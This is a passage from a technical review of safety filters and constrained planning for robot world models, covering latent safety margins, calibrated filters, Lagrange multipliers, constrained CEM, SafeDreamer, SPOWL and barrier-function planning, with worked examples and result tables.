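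Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, keeping three published models fixed and changing the search. These models read actions in blocks of five, but the standard CEM draws all five independently, so their random variations largely cancel within a block and the search explores only short movements. They instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times. Over 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 to 61 with the same models, cost functions and number of rollouts. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without changing the model, or 38% at the lower end of the 95% confidence range.

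By their definition, a plan that exploits the model also counts as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model. This fits Tian and colleagues' results on Wall, where stopping the search earlier gave better plans. How the planner chooses the plan to execute also matters. On Push-T, repeated actions helped CEM, which executes an average of its elites, but harmed a planner that executes a single sample. With the single sample, 35% of the planned five-step movements lay outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% with CEM. Averaging seems to cancel some of the extreme actions that model errors lead the search to choose.

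### A latent state that has lost the hazard

If the encoder discards information about a hazard, all the other tests can be misleading, because an accurate prediction may satisfy every constraint while the robot is touching an obstacle. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in the variable that determines which action is safe.

A probe is a simple network trained to predict a physical quantity from the latent state. Lee and colleagues used one to test the latent state when their planner failed on Push-T after they coloured the block red. The probe could still recover the block's position, but it explained only 49% of the variation in the block's angle, down from 95% on normal images. When they strongly darkened the images instead, it explained 37%. The planner reached the goal in 11% of the trials with the red block, and neither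 fine-tuning the predictor nor changing the search raised that by more than a few percentage points.

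## Defining the unsafe region and making the model see it

To keep a plan out of the failure set, a planner needs a margin function that it can compute from latent states. To build one, an engineer has to state which outcomes count as violations, and the encoder has to keep the information that distinguishes them from safe outcomes. When Lee and colleagues coloured the block red, the encoder lost that kind of information, and no later component could restore it.

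Researchers state the constraint in four main ways.

| Specification | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A measured distance to the hazard | Positions of the robot and the obstacles, usually from a simulator | Many hazards, such as a spill, have no distance to measure |
| Labelled images and a classifier | Images of safe states and of failures | A new constraint needs new labels and new training |
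| A picture supplied at run time | Many images with position labels, to teach the system which similarities matter | The picture is unlike the training images |
| A sentence supplied at run time | A pretrained vision-language model, and a margin for each sentence used in training | The system misreads the sentence, or the sentence does not fit the scene |

### Measured distance

If a hazard has a shape and a position, the margin can be a distance, as with the car and its round obstacle. A distance helps in training because it measures how close a safe state came to a violation. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) train safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace any they flag as unsafe. They train the filters on the true distance to the nearest obstacle where the simulator supplies it, and fall back on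 a classifier elsewhere.

A robot with only a camera has no such measurement and has to estimate it. In *JEPA-Shield* (2026), one network decodes the unsafe geometry from the current image, and another converts the world model's predicted latent states into the robot's relative motion. The safety check then compares physical positions rather than latent states. The system succeeded in 84.4% of runs on a car-parking task, 82.3% with a tractor-trailer and 99.0% in a photorealistic environment, with no observed violations.

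### Labelled failure images

For hazards without a formula, such as a spill, the margin comes from a classifier like that of Nakamura and colleagues. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, train theirs with this loss (symbols adapted):

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\big(0,\; m - \ell(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max\big(0,\; m + \ell(z)\big).$$

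The loss is zero for a safe image that scores above $m$ and for a failed one that scores below $-m$. It averages the two groups separately, so rare failures count as much as common safe states. But it does not reward higher scores for states further from failure. A robot 5 cm from an obstacle and one 50 cm from it can both score $m$, so the score is less informative than a distance.

A classifier can also separate the images well and still lead to a poor filter. Tabbara and colleagues tested a task in which a simulated humanoid robot has to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. They compared using all of the frozen DINOv2 encoder's outputs for the image patches with using a single summary vector. The classifier on the patch outputs correlated better with the true labels (0.77 against 0.45). But with the filter built on those outputs, the robot spent an average of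 3.5 time steps per episode in violation, compared with 1.3 for the summary vector and 5.0 with no filter. The researchers suspect that the patch outputs, more than 75,000 numbers per image, make it too hard to learn which states lead to a failure later. An engineer therefore has to test the complete filter, not only its classifier.

### A picture of what to avoid

A classifier fixes the constraint at training time. A robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of the left corner today and collect them there tomorrow. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome. The system encodes the image as $z_c$ and treats every sufficiently similar latent state as a failure:

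$$\mathcal F(z_c) = \{\, z : -\cos\big(p(z),\, p(z_c)\big) \le \tau \,\}.$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $p$ is a small network called the failure projector. The projector is necessary because two latent states can be similar for reasons unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues train it on pairs of images with known positions, so that the similarity of the projected vectors reflects the distance between the positions. On a simulated car, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) was 0.94 with the projector and 0.76 without it.

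During training, every image in the world model's data is a possible constraint. The resulting filter kept the car safe from 92% of the starting states that were truly safe. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle achieved 91% on that obstacle, so letting the constraint vary did not measurably reduce performance.

Split conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold $\tau$. The calibration data are pairs of images labeled as the same failure, and the threshold is wide enough to include a new such pair with a chosen probability. The labeling rule therefore determines the size of the failure set. When pairs within 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m counted as the same, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but at run time the filter applies the threshold to a learned prediction of future similarity. Agrawal and colleagues assume the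 errors in that prediction are small.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested AnySafe on a real arm sweeping objects with a brush. AnySafe recognised a failure region from a picture. Three ordinary filters, each with a classifier for its own region of the table, all missed it because it lay between two of those regions. The experiment used 1,300 recorded runs for the world model, 300 labelled trajectories for the projector and 4,000 labelled images for calibration. They assume that the user's picture resembles images the world model was trained on. The projector also limits what the user can specify with a picture. If it has learned to compare positions, the user can show where objects must not go, but cannot use a picture of a tipped cup to make the robot keep cups upright.

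### A sentence

Describing a constraint in a sentence is easier than supplying a picture of it. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter that accepts constraints such as "avoid the milk box". The filter uses the internal representation of the images, the sentence and the arm's position from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Training still requires a safety margin measured in the simulator, defined as the smallest distance between the named objects and the arm, including anything the arm holds, minus a threshold.

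Without a filter, a controller that ignored the constraint hit a named object in 76% of 50 pick-and-place scenes. The filter lowered this to 46%, but successful placements fell from 100% to 40%. A version of the filter that received the true object positions instead of images also had collisions in 46% of the scenes, so poor vision cannot fully explain the remaining collisions. Vision mattered more in a table-wiping task, where the filter reduced collisions from 84% to 72% with images and to 48% with true positions. The arm can overlap an object behind it in the camera image without touching it, and without depth information the filter often could not distinguish this from contact.

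The filter does respond to the sentence. When the controller steered towards the object named in the sentence, the arm touched it in 26% of the pick-and-place runs, compared with 74% when the controller steered towards an object the sentence did not mention. With objects that were new to the filter, the rates were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

An instruction can also describe the scene incorrectly. In one stacking task, the instruction named a cube of a certain colour, but the scene contained only cylinders, some in that colour and some in another. The filter still guided the arm to the cylinders of the named colour in 64% of the episodes. Some users would want that, while others would want the robot to stop and report the mismatch.

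Asking a vision-language model whether an image shows a violation would remove the need for simulator distances. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 failure images and 250 safe ones. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures. Four models detected at most 2% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86%, but it also marked 64% of the safe images as failures. A margin function trained on Gemini's labels would learn to treat almost half of the failure images as safe. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar weakness, especially for collisions between a robot and its surroundings, where the model has to relate the camera image to the robot's body and its points of contact.

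### Where unsafe examples come from

Learning a margin requires examples of failure, and many failures are too damaging to stage. Recording them is practical when they do little harm. For example, Kim and colleagues had a person operate a robot arm so that it sometimes overheated a pan of wax.

Simulation avoids real damage and provides labels, including for contacts that no camera would show. To test vision-language models, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai generated 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contained at least one violation. This high share is useful for training but does not measure how often a robot fails in use. Simulated images can also look different from real ones. *JEPA-Shield* addresses this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a real scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and renders realistic images from it.

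World models can also render the failures. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) transfers the motion of a recorded failure into the scene of a successful run. In one of its tasks, a two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it to its other hand and stacks it.

1. They fine-tune a video world model on 66 real episodes, 29 of which contain a missed pickup, a slip or a drop.
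2. They take the arm motion from a failed episode, the donor, and insert it at the matching step of a successful episode, the host.
3. The world model renders what would follow from the host's first image and the altered motion.
4. Vision-language models label what the video shows, which may differ from the intended failure, and human reviewers check the clips.

The labels have to come from the video because a motion that dropped one reel may leave another safely in the gripper. The procedure produced 75 usable failure clips from 108 candidates. Of these clips, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one.

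Santhosh and colleagues then trained a failure detector with and without these clips and tested it on a separate session of real recordings. The detector trained with the clips caught 33 of 36 failures and raised no false alarms in 41 clean episodes. The best detector trained on real data alone caught 28 and raised false alarms in five. The result is encouraging but rests on few events, and the two detectors also differed in the number and balance of their training examples. On a second set of tasks, a smaller model detected 53% of failures in placing a vial and a test tube in a rack, both with and without the clips.

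The method still needs real failures to copy, so it can produce more examples of rare failures but not a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. A world model also renders the videos, so if it mispredicts how a reel falls, the video will show the fall incorrectly, and a reviewer may accept it because it looks plausible.

### Why a shared latent state defeats every filter

More labels do not help if the encoder has already discarded the difference between a safe scene and an unsafe one. A filter that works from latent states is a function $r(z, a)$, which accepts or refuses the action $a$ in the latent state $z$. Suppose two observations $o$ and $o'$ have the same latent state. Then

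$$\mathrm{enc}(o) = \mathrm{enc}(o') \;\Rightarrow\; r(\mathrm{enc}(o), a) = r(\mathrm{enc}(o'), a) \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

If two scenes have the same latent state, and $a$ is safe in one but causes a collision in the other, the filter will be wrong in one of them whether it allows or blocks $a$. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that this applies to anything computed only from the latent state and the action, including a safety value function (the worst margin that will occur even if the safest actions follow), a barrier function or a monitor of the model's error. A different encoder can solve the problem, but only if the two scenes produce different observations.

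If a filter may only rarely accept an unsafe action, it will usually refuse in both scenes. The encoder's loss of information then makes the robot brake for obstacles that are not in its way.

### Overlap and the minimum number of refusals

Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this caution a filter needs because it works in a latent space. Because a neural encoder gives almost every image its own list of numbers, they group similar latent states and similar actions into cells instead of looking for exact matches. They then count the recorded transitions in each cell. A transition is one action and its outcome, and it is unsafe if the action leads to a violation, either immediately or during the backup manoeuvre that follows, such as braking.

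Let cell $j$ contain $n_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} n_j}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe transitions must refuse at least the share $D_0$ of the safe ones. It has to refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, and refusing such a cell also refuses its $n_j$ safe transitions. The filter therefore refuses at least $\sum_{b_j \ge 1} n_j$ safe transitions, and dividing by the total number of safe transitions gives $D_0$. No better bound is possible, because a filter that refuses only these cells refuses exactly this share.

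For example, suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe transitions and 0, 1 and 20 unsafe ones. The filter has to refuse the second and third cells, which contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. If the one unsafe transition in the second cell is mislabeled, the true overlap is 10%.

The overlap also depends on cell size, ranging from 100% when one cell holds every transition to zero when each transition has its own cell. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution but means little as an absolute figure. It also does not limit a trained classifier, which can assign different labels within a cell.

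### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs. In their simulated task, a ball moves through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The encoder receives two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. Each action is five pushes, and it is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data are 3,000 episodes of random actions.

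- **Planner's latent state.** The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns from its latent states.
- **Joint training.** The world model also has to predict the safety label, so the labels help shape the latent state that the planner and the filter share.
- **Separate encoder.** The world model stays as it is, and a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone. The planner uses the original latent state and the filter uses the new one.

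All three filters use the same small classifier, calibrated to accept an unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%. The calibration data contain 598 unsafe actions, each from a different episode. The threshold is the 11th-lowest score among these actions, since $\lfloor 0.02 \times 599 \rfloor = 11$, and the filters refuse every action that scores at or above it.

Mootz and colleagues built 600 scene pairs to test whether a latent state records the block's position. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is safe in only one. A filter separates the pair if it accepts the action in the safe scene and rejects it in the unsafe one.

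| | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block collisions only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

When the filters accepted unsafe actions at the same overall rate, the separate encoder's filter refused about half as many safe actions as the others. The planner's latent state retained no information about the block. The filter using that state refused both actions in 484 of the 600 pairs and accepted both in the other 116, so it would have let the ball hit the block in nearly a fifth of the pairs.

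The last two rows show how an average guarantee can hide this. All three filters accept about 2% of unsafe actions, as the calibration guarantees. But the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict many wall collisions, and a filter that predicts those well can meet the 2% limit while accepting 15% of the actions that lead to collisions with the block. An engineer should therefore check the acceptance rate for each kind of hazard separately.

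Mootz and colleagues measured the overlap using 100 groups of latent states. Using 50 or 200 groups changed the values, but the separate encoder always had the lowest overlap (0.52–0.54 and 0.37). The order of the other two depended on the number of groups, so the small difference between them in the table means little.

The comparison covers one environment and one world model. Besides using the labels differently, the separate encoder is a convolutional network that produces 20 numbers, while the other two are transformers that produce 192. Joint training used only one weight for the safety loss, and a larger weight might have preserved information about the block. The refusal rates also depend on the classifier itself. Given the true positions of the ball and block, the same classifier refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. In runs with a planner, the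 separate encoder's filter let the planner reach the most goals of the three, but more of its episodes ended in contact with a wall.

The other simulated tasks of Tabbara, Yang and colleagues provide some support. Violations fell for 16 of 18 filters when the safety training could adjust the encoder. With the summary vector, time in violation fell from 1.3 to 0.4 steps per episode in the apple task, and from 5.0 to 0.6 for a car avoiding two obstacles. But the world model's predictor, trained on the old latent states, no longer worked with the adjusted encoder. A separate encoder avoids this problem but requires running a second network.

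### Hazards that the camera does not show

An encoder trained on safety labels can keep only information that the observation contains. Kim and colleagues studied heat, a hazard that colour images barely show. In their simulation, a vehicle can safely cross a hot plate but burns if it stays too long, and the burn becomes visible only after the vehicle leaves the plate. A filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the plate, which avoided every image of a burnt vehicle but let the vehicle burn. A filter that also received infrared images drove it off in time.

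They found a similar problem with a real arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, where the safe response is to lift the pan. With colour images alone, the filter lifted it in only 3 of 20 trials. The world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, so the filter never learned that lifting was the safe action. Late detection was not the cause, since the filter tended to intervene early.

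Before building a filter, an engineer can estimate how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$. Kim and colleagues use the mutual information as a share of the label's entropy $H(Y)$, the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)} .$$

A value of 0 means the observation gives no information about the label, and 1 means it fully determines the label. For the wax, the estimated values were at least 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared. The same simple classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 for colour and 0.97 for infrared, which makes the colour camera look almost adequate. The test set for the wax had only four trajectories, but the simulation gave a similar contrast, 0.18 against 0.91.

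The remedy uses the infrared camera only in training. The encoder receives colour images, but the decoder must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from the latent state. This forces the latent state to carry an estimate of the temperature. A single colour image contains no more information than before, but the latent state also carries information from earlier frames, so the model can learn how the wax heats up over time. With this training, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time.

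Kim and colleagues found that the filter still could not time its interventions precisely. It intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than a filter with an infrared camera, which intervened just before the limit. The method also requires the visible history to show some sign of the danger. If two pans look alike but one was already hot when the robot picked it up, the model cannot distinguish them.

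In such cases the robot needs the sensor at run time. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) adds a thermal camera to a vision-language-action model. In one test, the robot had to ignore a mirror image of its target. Without a safety filter, a version with colour and thermal images succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for colour alone. The system's full model succeeded in only 4, so adding a sensor did not ensure that the robot used it well.

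## Putting the constraint inside the planner

A planner that can predict which states are unsafe can use that prediction in three ways. It can subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that enters the failure set. It can sort sampled plans by safety before it compares their rewards. Or it can make safety a constraint in an optimisation problem, so the solver keeps changing the plan until it satisfies the constraint.

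### How reward outbids a penalty

A penalty is the easiest method to add, because the search stays the same and only the score changes. Suppose a short route passes close to a post, and a detour around it costs 3 units of reward. The model predicts a 2% chance of collision on the short route, and the designer has set the penalty for a collision at 100. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2. That is less than the cost of the detour, so the planner takes the risk. With a collision probability $p$, a penalty $P$ and a detour cost $d$, it does so whenever

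$$pP < d, \qquad \text{that is, whenever } P < d/p .$$

Here $d/p$ is 150, so only a penalty above 150 makes the planner choose the detour. With a penalty of 100, a robot that makes this trip 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one collision.

The designer has to choose $P$ in advance, but $p$ and $d$ change with every scene. If the model predicts a 1% risk when the true risk is 2%, the penalty has to exceed 300. A very large penalty causes a different problem, because a learned model rarely predicts exactly zero risk. If the penalty is one million and the predicted risk is 0.01% on every route, the expected penalty is 100, so when reaching the goal is worth 50, the best plan is to stand still.

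Under strong assumptions one can calculate a sufficient penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats a failure as permanent, with a reward of $-C$ at every later step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure within $H^*$ steps, each ordinary step earns between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and rewards lose value by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step of delay. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. At worst, the safe action earns $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is therefore better if

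$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max} .$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ has to exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take up to 100 steps. So hazards that take longer to develop need larger penalties. The calculation assumes that every action has one certain outcome, so it doesn't cover the 2% risk in the example above.

If the penalty is too small, the best policy may enter an unsafe state deliberately. In an example from *ROSARL* (2023), the best policy under a penalty of 1 does this to avoid getting stuck for a while in another state. A penalty above 2 prevents this.

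Some planners penalize constraint violations so heavily that no reward can offset the penalty. *LS3* (2021), which plans with CEM in a latent space, gives a large negative reward to every sampled plan that breaks a constraint. If the check returns only yes or no and the penalty exceeds any possible difference in reward, every safe plan scores higher than every unsafe one, as if the planner had sorted the plans by safety first and then by reward.

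### Cost budgets and the Lagrange multiplier

Instead of guessing a price for harm, a designer can state how much harm is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$. The cost is usually 1 for a step in violation and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b ,$$

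where $b$ is the cost budget. The standard method turns the budget back into a penalty, but adjusts its size during training. The agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch of experience the algorithm updates the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - b)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty for violations rises when the average cost is over the budget and falls when it is under.

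In the example with the post, suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per trip. At $\lambda = 100$ the robot takes the short route and averages 0.02 collisions per trip, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 150 the robot takes the detour, its collision rate falls to zero, and $\lambda$ comes down again. The multiplier ends up hovering around 150, with the robot taking the short route on half of its trips. Over 1,000 trips it will have about ten collisions, which meets the budget.

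A budget on average cost therefore still allows violations. An average of 2 violating steps per episode could mean 2 in every episode, or 200 in one episode out of a hundred. Discounting weakens the budget further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 counts only about 5% as much as one at the start. A budget of zero would forbid violations in theory. But measured cost is never negative, so $\lambda$ could then only rise, and small errors in a learned cost would push it up even when the robot is safe.

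Adjusting the penalty weight during training can still work where no fixed weight does. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in their position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, which is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. For instance, $x$ could be how sharply a robot cuts a corner, $\cos x$ the time it takes and $\sin x$ the risk. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the best answer is to cut the corner partway, at $x = \pi/6$. But for any fixed weight $c$, the penalised score $\cos x + c \sin x$ is lowest at one of the two ends, so the robot cuts the corner completely if $c$ is below 1 and not at all if $c$ is above 1. An adaptive weight found the correct answer at every limit they tested, but only after they damped its updates, because the plain update rule does not converge on this problem.

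Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of the 20 runs came that close. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that works, but each attempt requires a full training run.

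The multiplier has two drawbacks for a robot. Training usually adjusts it in response to violations that have already happened. And if the engineer freezes $\lambda$ after training, it becomes a fixed penalty again, which the reward can outweigh in a scene unlike those in training.

### Constrained CEM

A planner can avoid penalty weights by comparing candidates on safety first and reward second. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) uses this order in the cross-entropy method (CEM), because a somewhat lower reward is usually tolerable, while even a small violation may not be. It samples policy parameters and limits each policy's expected cost. Later planners, such as the one in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), instead sample action sequences and evaluate them in a learned model. Each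 round differs from ordinary CEM only in how it selects the elite samples.

1. Predict the cost of each sampled sequence as well as its reward.
2. Mark as feasible every sequence whose cost is within the limit.
3. If there are enough feasible sequences to fill the elite set, take those with the highest reward. If not, take the sequences with the lowest cost and ignore reward.

Five sampled plans show how this differs from a penalty of 1.5 per unit of cost.

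| Plan | Reward | Cost | Reward − 1.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 7.5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With two elites, a nominal planner keeps A and B. The penalised planner keeps B and C, so the next round samples partly around a plan with a violation. Constrained CEM with a limit of zero keeps C and D. If all five plans had a violation, it would keep the two with the lowest cost, so the search reduces cost until it has found enough safe plans, then increases reward.

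When there are several constraints, the designer must also choose how to rank candidates that break them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks candidates first by the number of constraints they break, then by the size of the violation, and then by reward. A candidate that barely breaks two limits therefore ranks below one that badly breaks a single limit, which may not be what the designer wants. Another variant, in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), compares plans by their worst predicted cost instead of the average.

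Constrained CEM still averages its elite plans, and the mean of several safe plans can be unsafe. *JEPA-Shield* checks the final proposals as well as the sampled candidates. The CEM planner that Younger uses for comparison executes the mean plan only if that plan's rollout is safe, and otherwise executes the best sampled plan.

### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, brought constrained CEM and the Lagrange multiplier together in a world model trained from images. They extended DreamerV3 with a network that predicts the cost of each latent state, and with a cost critic, a network that estimates the cost still to come beyond the planning horizon. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 steps and refines them over six rounds. To decide whether a sequence is safe, it scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode:

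$$J_C' = \frac{L}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^t \hat c_t < b ,$$

where $H = 15$ is the horizon and $L$ the episode length. If too few sequences pass, the planner ranks all of them by cost. Otherwise it ranks those that pass by reward. At the end it samples a sequence from the final distribution and executes its first action, so it never checks the exact sequence that it starts to carry out.

Huang and colleagues set $b$ to 2.0 for tasks with camera images. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a plan passes if its predicted cost over 15 steps totals less than 0.03, so a single step with a predicted cost near 1 rules it out. They did not use a limit of zero because the cost network returns small positive numbers even for completely safe states, so no plan would have passed and the planner would have become too cautious to learn the task.

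This test does not detect hazards more than 15 steps away, so a second version ranks the plans that pass by reward minus $\lambda$ times the critic's estimate of long-run cost. A third version trains a policy inside the world model with a Lagrange multiplier. At run time, the robot follows that policy instead of searching for a plan, which is much faster. Huang and colleagues compared this third version with DreamerV3, which ignores cost.

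| Task | DreamerV3 reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, cost for skidding | 775 | 580 | 763 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, cost for hitting barriers | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

Avoiding skids reduced the reward by less than 2%, while avoiding the barriers reduced it by about 21%. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, compared with 72% for a policy trained with a penalty in its reward. SafeDreamer also had fewer safety violations but did not eliminate them. Its average cost was 2.2 per episode, compared with 14.1 for the other policy.

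Searching at run time earned more reward than the trained policy when obstacles moved, but it did worse at pushing a box. The robot pushes the box best by wedging its head into a gap in it. The trained policy learned this technique, but the search rarely found it with its limited number of short plans.

### Switching between a plan and a policy

A fixed cost limit is hard to set while the agent is still learning. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tested constrained CEM with a three-step horizon and two ways of estimating cost. When they counted only the cost of the three predicted steps, a limit of 1 allowed about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, and limits low enough to be safe reduced the reward considerably. When they added a critic's estimate of later cost, the estimates were high early in training because the agent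 was still unsafe. Low limits then blocked exploration, and high limits led to many more violations.

SPOWL takes its limits on reward and cost from a policy that it trains at the same time with a strict cost budget. The planner rolls this policy out several times in the world model and averages the predicted reward and cost. A sampled plan qualifies only if its reward is at least the policy's average and its cost is no higher than the policy's average. If no plan qualifies, the planner uses the policy's action sequences.

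A second comparison decides which action the robot executes. With $Q$ for the estimated future reward of an action and $Q_c$ for its estimated future cost, the robot takes the planned action if

$$Q(z, a_{\text{plan}}) \ge Q(z, \pi(z)) \quad \text{and} \quad Q_c(z, a_{\text{plan}}) \le Q_c(z, \pi(z)),$$

and the policy's action $\pi(z)$ otherwise. Over 60% of the executed actions came from planning. Planning helped most where the dynamics were simple or the robot had to push objects, while the policy learned faster on a four-legged robot with many joints.

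Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model but has no safety terms. Each cell gives reward and cost per episode after five million training steps.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point robot, press buttons among moving obstacles | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
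| Car, reach goals | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Ant-like robot, reach goals | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

On the point robot's goal task, SPOWL cut the cost by 97% and the reward by about 2%. With moving obstacles, it lost 70% of the reward and still had more violations than SafeDreamer, which barely attempted the task. The comparison is not entirely fair to SafeDreamer, because all methods received distance readings and joint positions, whereas Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mostly on images. On the ant-like robot, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and these often ended sooner.

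SPOWL's limit is also relative, since it requires only that a plan be predicted to be no worse than the policy. Unsafe plans can therefore meet the limit while the policy is unsafe. Latyshev and colleagues report that violations may occur early in training for this reason. This would rule out training on hardware that a collision could damage.

Oseni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nightmare Dreamer*, switch between two policies without searching over plans. One policy seeks reward, and the other minimises cost while imitating the first. At each step the system rolls out the reward-seeking policy in the world model and adds up the predicted cost. If the total exceeds a budget, the safe policy acts. The system never checks whether the safe policy can still avoid the hazard at that point, so it may switch too late. The cost stayed near zero on tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary,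 after a tenth of the experience that the model-free comparison methods received. Oseni and colleagues tested no other kind of task and compared against no other method with a world model. (Their printed rule for the multiplier lowers the price when cost exceeds the budget, which is presumably a sign error.)

### A barrier constraint at every step

Sampling planners use the constraint only to judge plans that they have already drawn. Younger instead uses it to direct the search. A network $g$ estimates the distance from a latent state to the nearest violation, and subtracting a buffer $\epsilon$ gives a barrier function $h(z) = g(z) - \epsilon$. Every step of the plan has to satisfy

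$$h(\hat z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(\hat z_k), \qquad \alpha = 0.05 .$$

The remaining clearance $h$ may shrink by at most 5% per step. A robot that starts with 1 m must still have at least 0.60 m after ten steps and 0.36 m after twenty, so it can approach the buffer without crossing it. If the robot is inside the buffer, $h$ is negative and the same condition makes it move back out. Requiring only $h \ge 0$ would let the robot approach at full speed until the last step.

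The condition protects the robot only if the robot always has an action that satisfies it. In an unrecoverable state it has none, and $g$ estimates distance without accounting for whether the robot can still stop. Other researchers use barrier functions to correct single actions, but Younger imposes the condition on the whole plan.

Both the dynamics and the barrier are neural networks, so the full problem cannot be solved directly. Younger uses successive convex programming, which replaces it with a series of simpler problems.

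1. Take a starting plan and roll it out in the world model.
2. Approximate the dynamics, reward and barrier by straight-line functions around that rollout.
3. Solve the simplified problem for a better plan. An extra term keeps the new plan close to the old one, where the approximation is accurate.
4. Roll the new plan out in the full model. Accept it if the real improvement is at least a quarter of what the approximation predicted. Otherwise reject it and try a smaller change.
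5. Repeat until the plan hardly changes, or for at most 40 rounds. Then execute the first action and plan again.

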